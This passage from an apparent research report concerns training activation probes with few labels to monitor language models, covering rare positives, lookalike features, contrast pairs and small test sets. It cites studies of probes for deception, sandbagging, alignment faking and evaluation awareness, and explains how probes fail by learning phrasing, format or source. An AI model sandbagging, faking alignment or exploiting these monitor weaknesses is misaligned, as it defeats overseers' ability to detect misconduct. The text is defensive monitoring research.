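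On the task of finding agricultural products, where 0.09% of examples were positive, the score for the rare class was 73.5 with anchors and 33.6 without them. (The score is the area under a learning curve, so it can exceed 1.) The version without anchors used a similarly sized random subset of the pool, which would contain about one positive per thousand examples, so the comparison mainly shows that looking near known examples helps. Choosing anchors by uncertainty instead of variety lowered the score only to 71.4, so the evidence that variety prevents lock-in is modest.

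A competition provides better evidence for combining variety with uncertainty. In *BioDCASE* (McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues, 2026), seven teams designed selection rules for recognising animal sounds from frozen embeddings with 500 labels. All ten entries combined the two. The table gives the average precision over the learning curve. Prevalence is the average number of target sounds per five-second clip divided by the number of sound types.

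| Recordings | Average prevalence | Random | Margin | Greedy k-centres | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada birds | 2.7% | 0.374 | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.625 |
| Hawaiian birds | 4.2% | 0.333 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.428 |
| Pennsylvanian birds | 6.9% | 0.433 | 0.419 | 0.453 | 0.490 |
| Antarctic whales | 32% | 0.465 | 0.457 | 0.477 | 0.502 |

The best entry's gain over random selection was larger where the sounds were rarer, ranging from 8% for the whales to 67% for the Sierra Nevada. Four datasets are too few to establish that rarity was the cause, though one would expect it to be. The overall winner scored each clip by its distance from the nearest labelled clip, and took uncertainty into account only once the classifier had become fairly confident on average.

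Greedy k-centres did well here, although it failed in Coleman and colleagues' tests. At least 48% of the Sierra Nevada clips contained none of the target sounds, so the unusual clips may often have been the ones with a bird in them. A deceptive reply may look quite ordinary in a pool of chatbot conversations, so greedy k-centres may not work as well there.

Markov and colleagues chose training examples for OpenAI's filter in three ways that a developer could adapt. They took some at random, some at random from those scoring above a threshold, and some with scores near one half. They also adjusted the sampling to increase variety in the examples' metadata. They report that, for rare categories, active learning found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling. If only 0.04% of examples are positive, even a 22-fold increase gives less than one positive per 100 labels, so a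 small project on a concept this rare needs a better starting probe or a pool with a higher share of positives.

For a probe, a batch of twenty might contain ten examples from the top 1% of scores, five from the neighbourhoods of varied starting examples, and five chosen at random from the whole pool. Drawing the first ten from different clusters is better than taking the ten highest scores, which may be near-duplicates. Near-duplicates probably used up the labels when Coleman and colleagues' search did poorly on a pool of 10 billion images. The neighbourhood examples may help find kinds of positives that the probe scores low, if the developer has thought of those kinds. The five random examples will rarely include a positive, but they supply ordinary negatives and an unbiased estimate of prevalence. These proportions are a guess, since nobody seems to have compared such mixtures for probes.

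### A handful of positives and many negatives

If the search finds only a few positives, the developer has plenty of negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether training on all of them works better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. For spam detection, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9b with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives. For honesty, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with 340 negatives from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to give false answers. They varied the number of positives and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

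They kept only cases where the model knew the right answer. For spam, they asked the model to classify each email and discarded those it got wrong. For honesty, they kept questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, that the model answered correctly before it was put under any pressure. Otherwise, a false answer might be an honest mistake. For spam, this filtering also makes the test easier because it removes emails that confuse the model. A developer could not filter unlabelled traffic this way, since doing so requires the true label.

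The next table shows how much the imbalanced sets improved on balanced ones, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. Recall is the share of positives caught at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives. The text messages test how well the email probes work on a different kind of spam.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
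| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The mean-difference probe offers a simple explanation for why the AUROC gain fades. If an activation entry has variance σ² within each class, the same entry of μ₊ − μ₋ has variance σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each, the variance is 0.67σ². Increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.33σ², about as much as doubling both classes would. With 100 of each, increasing the negatives to 1,750 also roughly halves the variance, but the drop is only from 0.02σ² to 0.01σ² because the error was already small.

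The losses on text messages are a concern for monitoring, because a probe trained on a thousand ordinary emails learns what ordinary emails look like, and some of that may be wrong for other text. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because a developer with three positives can't tell in advance which five probes will be best. Attention probes did worse in AUROC on the imbalanced sets and often had high recall when trained on balanced ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the classes equally when training linear and sparse-autoencoder probes, which is a sensible default with so few positives.

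Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives. On Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, spam probes generally improved with model size, most clearly at 1 to 10 positives. The trend was uneven, and on text messages, probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than those on the 4-billion one. Spam is an easy concept for current models, so the trend may not hold for subtle misconduct.

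### Positives written by a model

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini generate extra spam emails from the 1 to 10 real ones. It generated at most five at a time, with all the existing examples in its prompt, and their program rejected exact duplicates. For the five best probes, adding one generated email per real one worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, two generated emails per real one worked best.

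Performance fell when Tyagi and Heimersheim used synthetic emails to enlarge the set of positives to 10 or 20 times its original size, especially when they started with very few real emails. At 20 times, 95% of the positives are synthetic, so the average positive activation mostly reflects how GPT-4o-mini writes spam. Consistent with this, probes that compare an activation with the class averages got much worse, while sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving. When Tyagi and Heimersheim read the synthetic emails, they found that some were very similar to each other.

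Markov and colleagues found something similar with a much larger dataset. Their filter improved when they added examples that GPT-3 had written from existing ones and people had then labelled. But it got worse when they added twice as many synthetic examples as they had real ones and took the labels from the prompts.

Spam may be a favourable case, because language models' training data contains a great deal of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that a model may be poor at writing varied examples of misconduct at the edge of its abilities, and that people may be unable to check them. It is safer to use written positives to start a search, then drop them from the training set as real ones are found.

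### Can unlabelled traffic stand in for negatives?

If misconduct is rare, nearly all unlabelled traffic is negative, so a developer could use it as negatives without paying for labels. Kramár and colleagues used random coding and chat traffic as harmless training data for Google's cyberattack probes. They added harmless security questions labelled by experts, because random traffic contains few requests that resemble an attack. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) is more cautious and leaves unlabelled passages out of both training and testing.

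Hidden positives do little harm to a mean-difference probe. If a share π of the traffic is positive, its average activation is (1 − π)μ₋ + πμ₊, and the probe's direction becomes

μ₊ − [(1 − π)μ₋ + πμ₊] = (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋).

If the labelled positives are typical of the hidden ones, the direction stays the same but gets shorter, so on average the ranking doesn't change.

Logistic regression is more vulnerable to positives hidden among the unlabelled conversations. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,750 unlabelled conversations contain about 17 hidden positives, which could easily outnumber the labelled ones. A lightly regularised probe can separate the labelled positives from the unlabelled conversations perfectly by learning whatever distinguishes the labelled positives from the hidden ones. A strong L2 penalty and equal class weights reduce this effect. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the problem mostly disappears,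 because 1,750 conversations have an 84% chance of containing no hidden positives.

The damage is worse when the hidden positives differ in kind from the labelled ones, because training then lowers the scores of the examples that the search has yet to find. Choosing negatives for their difficulty has a similar risk. *Positive and Unlabeled Learning through Negative Selection and Imbalance-aware Classification* (2018) treats proteins not known to have a given function as negatives and trains on those that the classifier is least sure about. Any that do have the function are likely to be among those chosen.

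Unlabelled conversations should therefore stay in the pool even while they serve as negatives. A probe can't fairly score conversations it was trained on, but Markov and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their training data in two, training a model on each half, and using it to score the other half. They flagged examples whose score disagreed with the label and had people check a random portion of them. The same procedure could be used on unlabelled traffic, where it would flag high-scoring "negatives" for a labeller, and some of these may be the positives the project lacks.

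## Which labels separate the intended concept from a lookalike?

A probe can learn the wrong concept even from many positive examples. Suppose a developer wants to detect harmful requests, and every harmful request labelled so far mentions weapons while none of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects weapons fits these labels as well as one that detects harm. The two probes give different answers only for inputs such as a history question about muskets or a request for help with poisoning someone. We'll call these inputs counterexamples, because each contains either the concept or its lookalike but not both.

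If 2% of the pool are counterexamples, random sampling finds one per 50 labels on average. Twenty random labels have a 67% chance of containing none, and a 90% chance of finding at least one requires 114 labels. A random test set hardly reveals the problem either, because the weapons probe is right about the other 98% of inputs. Its AUROC is also about 0.98 if its mistakes are equally common in both classes.

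### Probes that learned a lookalike

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. GPT-4o then made the malicious prompts harmless without changing their grammar, for instance by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

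The malicious and ordinary prompts came from different datasets, so any difference between the datasets could serve as a lookalike. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the original task. The result is therefore a warning about this kind of training data more than about probes in general.

Plausibility is a lookalike for truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Popular misconceptions would separate the two, because they are widely accepted but false.

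Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found the same problem with backgrounds in photographs. They trained logistic-regression probes for 148 kinds of object, with 50 positives and 50 negatives each. Average accuracy was 83% on ordinary photographs but 55% after they replaced the backgrounds with random ones. They also trained second probes to recognise the first probes' false positives. The second probes detected the object with 74% accuracy even though it never appeared in their training data, compared with 81% for the originals. This is weaker evidence against the original probes than it seems, because false positives are the negatives with the highest scores, and a probe trained to recognise them would partly reproduce the original direction even if that direction were correct.

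### When uncertainty points to counterexamples

Whether an uncertainty rule finds counterexamples depends on how strongly the model represents the lookalike. Suppose only two directions in activation space matter, one for harm and one for weapons. Harmful requests have coordinate 1 along the harm direction, and harmless ones have −1. Requests about weapons have coordinate r along the weapons direction, and all others have −r. If the labelled positives are all harmful requests about weapons and the labelled negatives are all harmless requests about other things, the positives are at (1, r) and the negatives at (−1, −r). Logistic regression and the mean-difference probe then both give weights in the direction (1, r).

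A labelled positive gets a score proportional to 1 + r². A harmful request that doesn't mention weapons is at (1, −r) and gets a score proportional to 1 − r². The last column of the table is the share of training labels that must be counterexamples before a mean-difference probe classifies new counterexamples correctly. This share is (1 − 1/r²)/2 when r is above 1.

| Strength of lookalike, r | Counterexample's score, if a labelled positive scores 1 | Share of counterexamples needed |
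|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | none |
| 1 | 0 | any |
| 2 | −0.6 | 37.5% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 44% |

If r is 1, the counterexample is exactly on the decision boundary, and margin sampling picks it first. If r is 3, the probe is confidently wrong about it, and margin sampling ranks almost any borderline input above it. *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020) raises this objection to uncertainty sampling in general, which can keep refining one boundary while ignoring regions where the classifier's probabilities are unreliable. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels dogs with light fur as cats.

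A Gaussian-process probe could in principle detect the counterexample at r = 3, because labels in the direction (1, 3) leave the counterexample with 36% of its latent variance and inputs like the labelled ones with almost none. But real activations also vary in thousands of other directions. If 90% of an activation's squared length lies in directions that no label covers, the counterexample keeps 93.6% of its variance and an ordinary input keeps 90%, a difference that would be easy to miss.

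### Evidence from pretrained models

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that uncertainty sampling finds counterexamples. They started with a few randomly chosen labeled examples, then in each round fine-tuned a pretrained model and labeled the examples it was least confident about.

The main test was Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training pool, 95% of the birds had the matching background, but only half did in the test images. Another task was to detect people in photographs that usually showed buildings when people were present and trees when they were absent. The other two tasks tested performance on unfamiliar camera locations and product reviewers. The last column shows the number of labels used by random sampling divided by the number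 uncertainty sampling needed to match its final accuracy.

| Task | Starting labels | Labels added | Accuracy gain, points | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40 | 320 | 11 | 5× |
| People in photographs | 40 | 320 | 2 | 1.6× |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | 1,456 | 9 | 1.8× |
| Amazon reviews | 10 | 90 | 1 | 1.3× |

On Waterbirds, the rule picked far more mismatched images than random sampling would have, and accuracy on those images rose by 25 points. The gain grew as mismatched images became rarer in the pool. However, when 5% of the pool is mismatched, forty random images include at least one mismatched image 87% of the time, so most runs already had some evidence of the intended task. The problem is harder when none of the labeled examples is mismatched.

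Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or made results worse. On Waterbirds, it selected too many images with water backgrounds, whatever the bird. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making both the concept and the lookalike linearly separable. They tested this by training linear classifiers on the activations to identify the combination of bird and background. Accuracy was 40% with pretraining and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference supports their explanation, but 40% is still poor separability if separability is supposed to explain a fivefold reduction in labels.

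This explanation is encouraging for probes because the separability test used frozen activations, as a probe does. But the models that chose the examples were fine-tuned in every round, so their features could adapt to each counterexample, while a probe can only reweight fixed features. Uncertainty sampling also did no better than random sampling on tissue slides and satellite images, which are unlike the photographs used in pretraining. Uncertainty sampling may also fail for a concept that a language model represents poorly.

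### How many counterexamples change the probe?

Finding more counterexamples to label doesn't always improve accuracy on them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labels and added 500. About 36% of the examples chosen by uncertainty were counterexamples, compared with 3.6% of those drawn at random. Choosing by uncertainty raised accuracy on counterexamples from 25% to 41% on images that pair a digit with a photograph. But on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy was 40% with either method.

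Chew and Wang give two reasons why chosen examples can have little effect. The thousands of older labels dilute them, and a large network can memorise them without changing how it classifies anything else. Dilution matters less with only forty labels in total, but a probe with thousands of weights can still memorise the chosen examples.

A mean-difference probe also responds slowly because it averages its examples. If a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 positives, one exception hardly moves the average, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out. In the two-direction example with r = 3, a mean-difference probe with 40 ordinary labels needs 33 counterexamples. Random drawing would never reach that proportion, because counterexamples would stay at 2% of the labels however many examples the developer labeled.

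If only the concept and lookalike directions mattered, lightly regularised logistic regression would need just one counterexample. But if 90% of each activation's squared length is unique to that example and perpendicular to all the others, the probe can use this unique part to fit a counterexample. With 40 ordinary labels, the widest-margin probe then needs 13 counterexamples before it classifies new ones correctly. This number grows with the number of ordinary labels, so random drawing would take about 1,000 labels to supply enough counterexamples, by which point the probe needs 20. For a strong lookalike, it therefore makes sense to collect a dozen or more counterexamples and give them extra weight in training.

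### Keeping several dissimilar probes

One way to address confident mistakes is to train several probes that all fit the labels but rely on different features, then label the inputs on which they disagree. A bootstrap ensemble is unsuitable because its members tend to rely on the same mixture of features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) instead trains the members to differ. Each member has to fit the labelled data, and a penalty pushes the members' predictions on unlabelled inputs towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would fail, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every input while using the same feature.

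The test used a version of Waterbirds in which the type of bird always matched the background in the training images. Each method's score is its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, and using chosen labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. The pair trained to differ scored 82.4%. With four labels, this last method beat two others that used 128.

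The unlabelled images in this experiment included many mismatched birds, but in a pool with only 2% counterexamples, the harm probe and the weapons probe agree on 98% of inputs. They are so far from independent that the pair would incur a large penalty. Training would favour a second probe that relied on something unrelated, such as the language of the request. Many such probes fit all twenty labels when the activations have thousands of dimensions. Labelling an input on which the two resulting probes disagree would rule out the language probe but might not help separate harm from weapons.

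A developer who suspects a particular lookalike can search for its counterexamples more directly. For example, the developer can detect weapons with a word list, get a rough judgement of harm from a prompted language model, and label the requests where the two disagree. If the language model is right 95% of the time whether or not the request mentions weapons, the two disagree on 6.8% of the pool, and labelling those requests would find one counterexample per 3.6 labels instead of one per 50. This won't work if the language model makes the same mistake as the word list, and it doesn't help with lookalikes that nobody has thought of.

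### Contrast pairs

A developer can write counterexamples instead of searching for them. A contrast pair consists of two inputs that are as similar as possible but have opposite labels. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' pairs, both inputs ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated, with yes and no as options A and B, but one input ends with A and the other with B. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's removes what they share, including the topic and most of the wording.

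Pairs can also reduce the number of examples a mean-difference probe needs. If 90% of the variance in the activations comes from content that both versions share, ten pairs give as stable a direction as 100 unpaired examples of each class. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that pairs worked much better for detecting the intermediate values a model computes while answering a question. In one test, minimal pairs scored 0.91, while the best ordinary probe scored 0.19 with up to 5,249 distinct questions.

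The main risk is that the two versions also differ in some way unrelated to the concept. If the positive version always ended in A, the probe could learn to recognise the letter. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by making A and B equally common among the positives. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that used only the number of special characters, so neither feature alone explains the probe's performance. But the probe also gave test-like scores to users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems, so it may partly detect the style of a benchmark.

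Centring the activations separately for each added word also removes that word's effect. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) appends a positive or negative word to each prompt, groups the activations by that word, and subtracts each group's average. This works when the correct word varies from prompt to prompt. If the positive word were always correct, centring would remove the concept along with the word's effect.

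Small edits can also teach too narrow a concept. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that if the edits change only some of the features that determine the label, the unchanged ones look irrelevant to the classifier. For example, pairs that differ only in the name of a dangerous substance would teach a probe to ignore the requester's stated intention. The paper proves that training on such pairs can be worse than using none. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples for a language-inference task improved generalisation no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made the model less robust. Both papers studied models trained on text, so the damage to a probe could be smaller or larger.

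A safer design includes examples with both the concept and its suspected lookalike, with each one alone, and with neither. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes that distinguish tests from real use. When all the tests looked like benchmarks and all the real requests were casual, a probe could reach nearly 100% accuracy by detecting the format. The paper therefore uses rewritten prompts, so that both tests and real requests appear in both formats. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the labeled examples are counterexamples, with only the concept or only the lookalike, and the lookalike cancels out of the difference between the class means.

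### Where the training examples come from

A probe can learn to detect the source of the examples instead of the intended concept. Developers often train deception probes on text that another model wrote or that follows instructions to deceive, but they want to catch deception that the monitored model produces without being told to. If only the deceptive examples came from the monitored model, a probe could learn to recognise that model's writing. *Telling FIBS* (2026) built a set of 163,016 transcripts for detecting knowing falsehoods, and added text by other models to some groups to prevent this.

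Synthetic data make it easier to plan for a known lookalike. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes to detect a model that only pretends to go along with its training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the examples. The negatives included 75 pairs in which the model discusses the threat of retraining at length but still upholds its values, so a mention of the threat alone didn't predict the label.

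Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how poorly a probe trained on a single source can generalize. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model lied about insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging). A probe trained on the sandbagging data scored 0.869, so the activations contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the role-play labels had led the first probe to rely on something else.

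They then restricted the role-play probe to 8–15 of the 100 main directions in which the role-play activations varied. Choosing these directions with labels from the new dataset raised AUROC to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. They also had a language model describe each direction from its most extreme examples and judge whether it would generalise. Restricting the probe to the directions the model favoured gave AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.662, without any labels from the new datasets. Restricting probes to different directions could also be an easy way to produce the dissimilar probes described above, although nobody seems to have used such probes to choose which examples to label.

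Checkervarty's results on transfer between kinds of conversation suggest that some concepts need this variety much more than others. For a concept that transfers poorly, forty labels from four sources are probably more useful than forty from one, as long as each source contains both positives and negatives, since otherwise the source itself predicts the label.

### What a good score says about the model

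An accurate probe can be misleading evidence that a model represents a concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the probe on a control task, whose labels are random. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If both accuracies are high, the probe may be memorising labels instead of reading the concept from the activations.

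Selectivity doesn't detect lookalikes. If conversations never repeat, no probe can predict random labels for new ones, so control accuracy on a test set is about 50% for any probe. The weapons probe would then be about as selective as the harm probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a more useful control, the best classifier based on surface differences between the two groups. The word-counting classifier serves as this control for the harm probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues, and it leaves little of the probes' accuracy for a representation of harm to explain.

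Counterexamples give stronger evidence than random test inputs. In our example, only about two of 100 random test inputs can distinguish the harm probe from the weapons probe. Twenty counterexamples kept out of training would distinguish them easily, because the weapons probe would get nearly all of them wrong. However, these counterexamples rule out only the lookalike they were chosen to expose, and a probe's accuracy on them doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary traffic.

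Choosing the training examples can also weaken the evidence that the model itself represents the concept. If ten random examples are enough for a probe to learn a concept, the concept must be prominent in the activations, but if a person carefully wrote ten pairs, some of the information came from that person's choices. After many rounds of added counterexamples, a linear probe might combine topic, phrasing and tone into a good detector of harm even if the model has no separate representation of harm. That detector can be enough for a developer who wants a monitor, but a researcher who wants to know what the model believes or intends needs further evidence, such as whether changing the activation along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour.

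A probe's failure is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, but labels from the right source raised it to 0.869. The first score alone could have suggested that Llama-3.1-8B barely represents that kind of deception.

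## How should the process be run and judged?

A budget of 100 labels has to cover both training and testing the probe. We suggest using 60 labels for training and 40 for testing, as follows.

1. Remove near-copies from the pool, then draw 40 examples at random, label them and set them aside as the test set. Labelling ordinary examples first shows where the definition of the concept is vague, before any training label depends on it.
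2. Run the pool through the model once and store the average activation at three layers, from the middle of the model to two thirds of the way up. With three layers, the developer doesn't have to bet on one.
3. Choose 30 training examples without using a probe, because a probe's scores are unreliable at this stage. If the pool has known kinds, draw equal numbers at random from each. Otherwise, cluster the activations and take a typical example from each of the 30 largest clusters.
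4. Train one probe per layer, all with the same fixed penalty, and average their scores.
5. Spend the other 30 labels in six batches of five. For each pick, take a random example with probability 0.2, and otherwise take the example closest to the decision boundary. Retrain after each batch. The random picks can reveal confident mistakes, which margin sampling would never select.
6. If the predictions settle early, stop and spend the remaining labels on more random test examples.
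7. Score the test set once. Then retrain on all 100 labels and deploy that probe.

The last step, retraining on all the labels, matters because the labels held out for testing could also improve the probe. Interpolated from Checkervarty's curves for real examples, the AUROC with 100 random training labels would be about 0.03 higher than with 60 for high-stakes situations, and about 0.12 higher for instruction-following. Retraining recovers most of this difference. The test score is for the probe trained on 60 labels, so it probably slightly understates the deployed probe's performance.

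Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure on a probe, so the numbers in it are guesses. The procedure assumes that at least about a fifth of the pool is positive. For a rarer concept, the first training labels should be used to search for positives.

### Layers and penalties without a validation set

Researchers usually choose a classifier's settings with a validation set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. These sets can be as large as the labelling budget that active learning is supposed to reduce. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026), the validation sets held 477 to 1,596 labelled examples, and the labelling budget for the selection rules was 1,000.

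In that paper, a few dozen validation labels were enough to decide when to stop training and when to switch between two ways of updating the model. Changing the size of the validation set altered the final F1 score by at most 0.007, but this only shows that the timing of those decisions hardly affected the result. Comparing many layers is harder. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, each layer's AUROC has a random error of about 0.05. If those errors were independent, the best-looking of 80 equally good layers would appear about 0.12 better than it is. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but the choice of layer would still be mostly luck.

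Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, instead suggest making an informed guess by picking any layer from the middle of the model to two thirds of the way up, which means layers 16 to 21 for Llama-3.1-8B. This range includes the layers that worked best for sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Bajwa and Poesio's tests (19 and 20), but not the best one for deception (12). Averaging over several layers limits the damage from a wrong guess, and a developer working on deception might add an earlier layer.

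They also found that the average should cover only the tokens of the reply, because including the prompt made the activations of preferred and rejected replies indistinguishable. If the concept concerns the user's request, however, the average has to include the prompt.

*Geometric Consistency Based Label-Free Validation for Checkpoint Selection in Audio Active Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose which training step to keep, with no spare labels, for a small classifier trained on frozen audio embeddings. A poor choice also affects which examples get labeled in the next round. A linear probe can avoid this problem. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so one can train it until it converges.

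Leave-one-out cross-validation can help set the strength of the penalty. It trains the probe on all but one of the labeled examples, predicts the label of the one left out, and repeats this for each example. It needs no extra labels and takes seconds. The scores are too noisy to separate similar penalties, but they can rule out a terrible one. When two penalties do about equally well, the stronger one should give a steadier direction, though counterexamples will change the probe less.

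### Batches and doubtful labels

Gonsior and colleagues found that the selection rules ranked similarly across small batch sizes but quite differently at very large ones. They recommend a batch size of 20 for studies that can test only one, but with only 30 labels, that would allow hardly any feedback.

Even a batch of five can contain near-duplicates. A simple precaution is to centre the activations and skip any candidate whose cosine similarity to an earlier pick in the batch is above, say, 0.9. A few pairs near the threshold are worth reading to check that it suits the pool. With a Gaussian-process probe, one can instead provisionally add each pick to the training set with its predicted label and recompute the uncertainty, which lowers the scores of similar candidates.

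Selection also tends to pick the examples that people label worst. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) point out that examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, and that uncertainty rules may keep choosing garbled or wrongly labelled examples from a poor dataset. If labellers got 5% of ordinary examples and 20% of borderline ones wrong, thirty random labels would contain 1.5 errors on average, and thirty borderline labels would contain six. Switching to another selection rule probably won't solve this. Gonsior and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which label noise hurt performance significantly and no rule stood out as more robust.

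Taking the majority of three independent labellers would reduce the 20% error rate to 10.4%, but at three times the cost. It's cheaper to let labellers answer "unclear" and get a second opinion only on those examples and on labels that contradict a confident prediction. The second labeller shouldn't see the probe's score, because it could sway them to reject correct labels on the counterexamples the probe needs. Examples that people still disagree on can be left out of training, but leaving them out of the test set would make the probe look better than it will be on real traffic.

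### When to stop

The usual stopping rule is based on performance on a validation set, which a small project doesn't have. Xia and colleagues describe rules based on the classifier's predictions or its uncertainty instead. For a probe, one could set aside 1,000 unlabelled examples and count how many of the probe's yes-or-no predictions on them change after each batch. Fewer than ten changes after each of three successive batches would be a reasonable signal to stop.

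However, stable predictions can be wrong. If a probe has learned to detect weapons instead of harm, its predictions may still stabilize quickly. If the label of a randomly chosen example contradicts a confident prediction, the developer should keep labeling, regardless of the count.

*Efficient Biological Data Acquisition through Inference Set Design* (2024) uses the newest batch as a test. If the model predicts those labels well enough, labelling stops and the model fills in the rest of the pool. This stopping rule is cautious because the batch contains the examples the model was least confident about, so its accuracy there should be lower than on the remaining ones. In every trial that selected examples this way, the accuracy at the stopping point was above the target. But five examples are too few for this test, because a probe with only 55% accuracy would still get all five right 5% of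 the time. Twenty correct predictions in a row would be better evidence, because a probe would need 86% accuracy to have the same 5% chance. The stopping rule also relies on confident predictions being accurate, so it fails on lookalikes as well.

In *Smooth Sailing*, Jukić and Šnajder (2023) measure how smoothly the layers of a fine-tuned language model represent the chosen examples and random ones. They interpret low smoothness as a sign that the model still has something to learn from the examples, and they stop labelling when the chosen examples have been smoother than random ones in two successive rounds. This measure doesn't carry over directly to probes, because training a probe leaves the network's layers unchanged. A developer could instead compare the probe's error rates on chosen and random examples, but the procedure above supplies only about six random ones.

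Xia and colleagues note that most stopping rules assume every label takes the same effort. If the last few examples are borderline cases that need two experts to label, it makes sense to stop earlier.

### What forty test labels can show

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of its random error. For an AUROC of A measured on n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

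SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₊n₋),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives.

If A is 0.9, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 20 examples of each class, the three terms in the brackets are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.81, which add up to 1.06. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051. A measured AUROC of 0.90 is therefore compatible with a true value from about 0.80 to nearly 1.

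| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.01 |

The first row shows what labeling 40 random examples would give on average if a tenth of the pool were positive. The small number of positives limits the precision, so adding negatives hardly helps.

Forty labels are enough to tell a good probe from a useless one, but too few to tell whether choosing the training examples helped. We estimated earlier that cutting label needs by a third would be equivalent to gaining about 0.025 in AUROC for high-stakes situations. Testing the probes trained with and without selection on the same examples helps, because their errors partly cancel. With 40 balanced test labels and an error correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two scores has a standard error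 of 0.032. Detecting a gain of 0.025 at two standard errors would take about 260 such labels. A developer with 100 labels therefore can't check whether the selection rule helped, and has to rely on other people's experiments.

### Why chosen labels give biased estimates

The 40 test labels are still needed, because estimating performance from the examples that the selection rule chose can be badly misleading. Suppose a probe misclassifies 40% of 100 borderline examples and 2% of 900 clear ones. Its true error rate is 5.8%, but if the rule takes half its picks from each group, the expected error rate on those picks is 21%.

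Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving each example a weight that depends on how likely the rule was to choose it. If the pool has N examples and the rule makes M picks, the weight of the m-th pick is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ],

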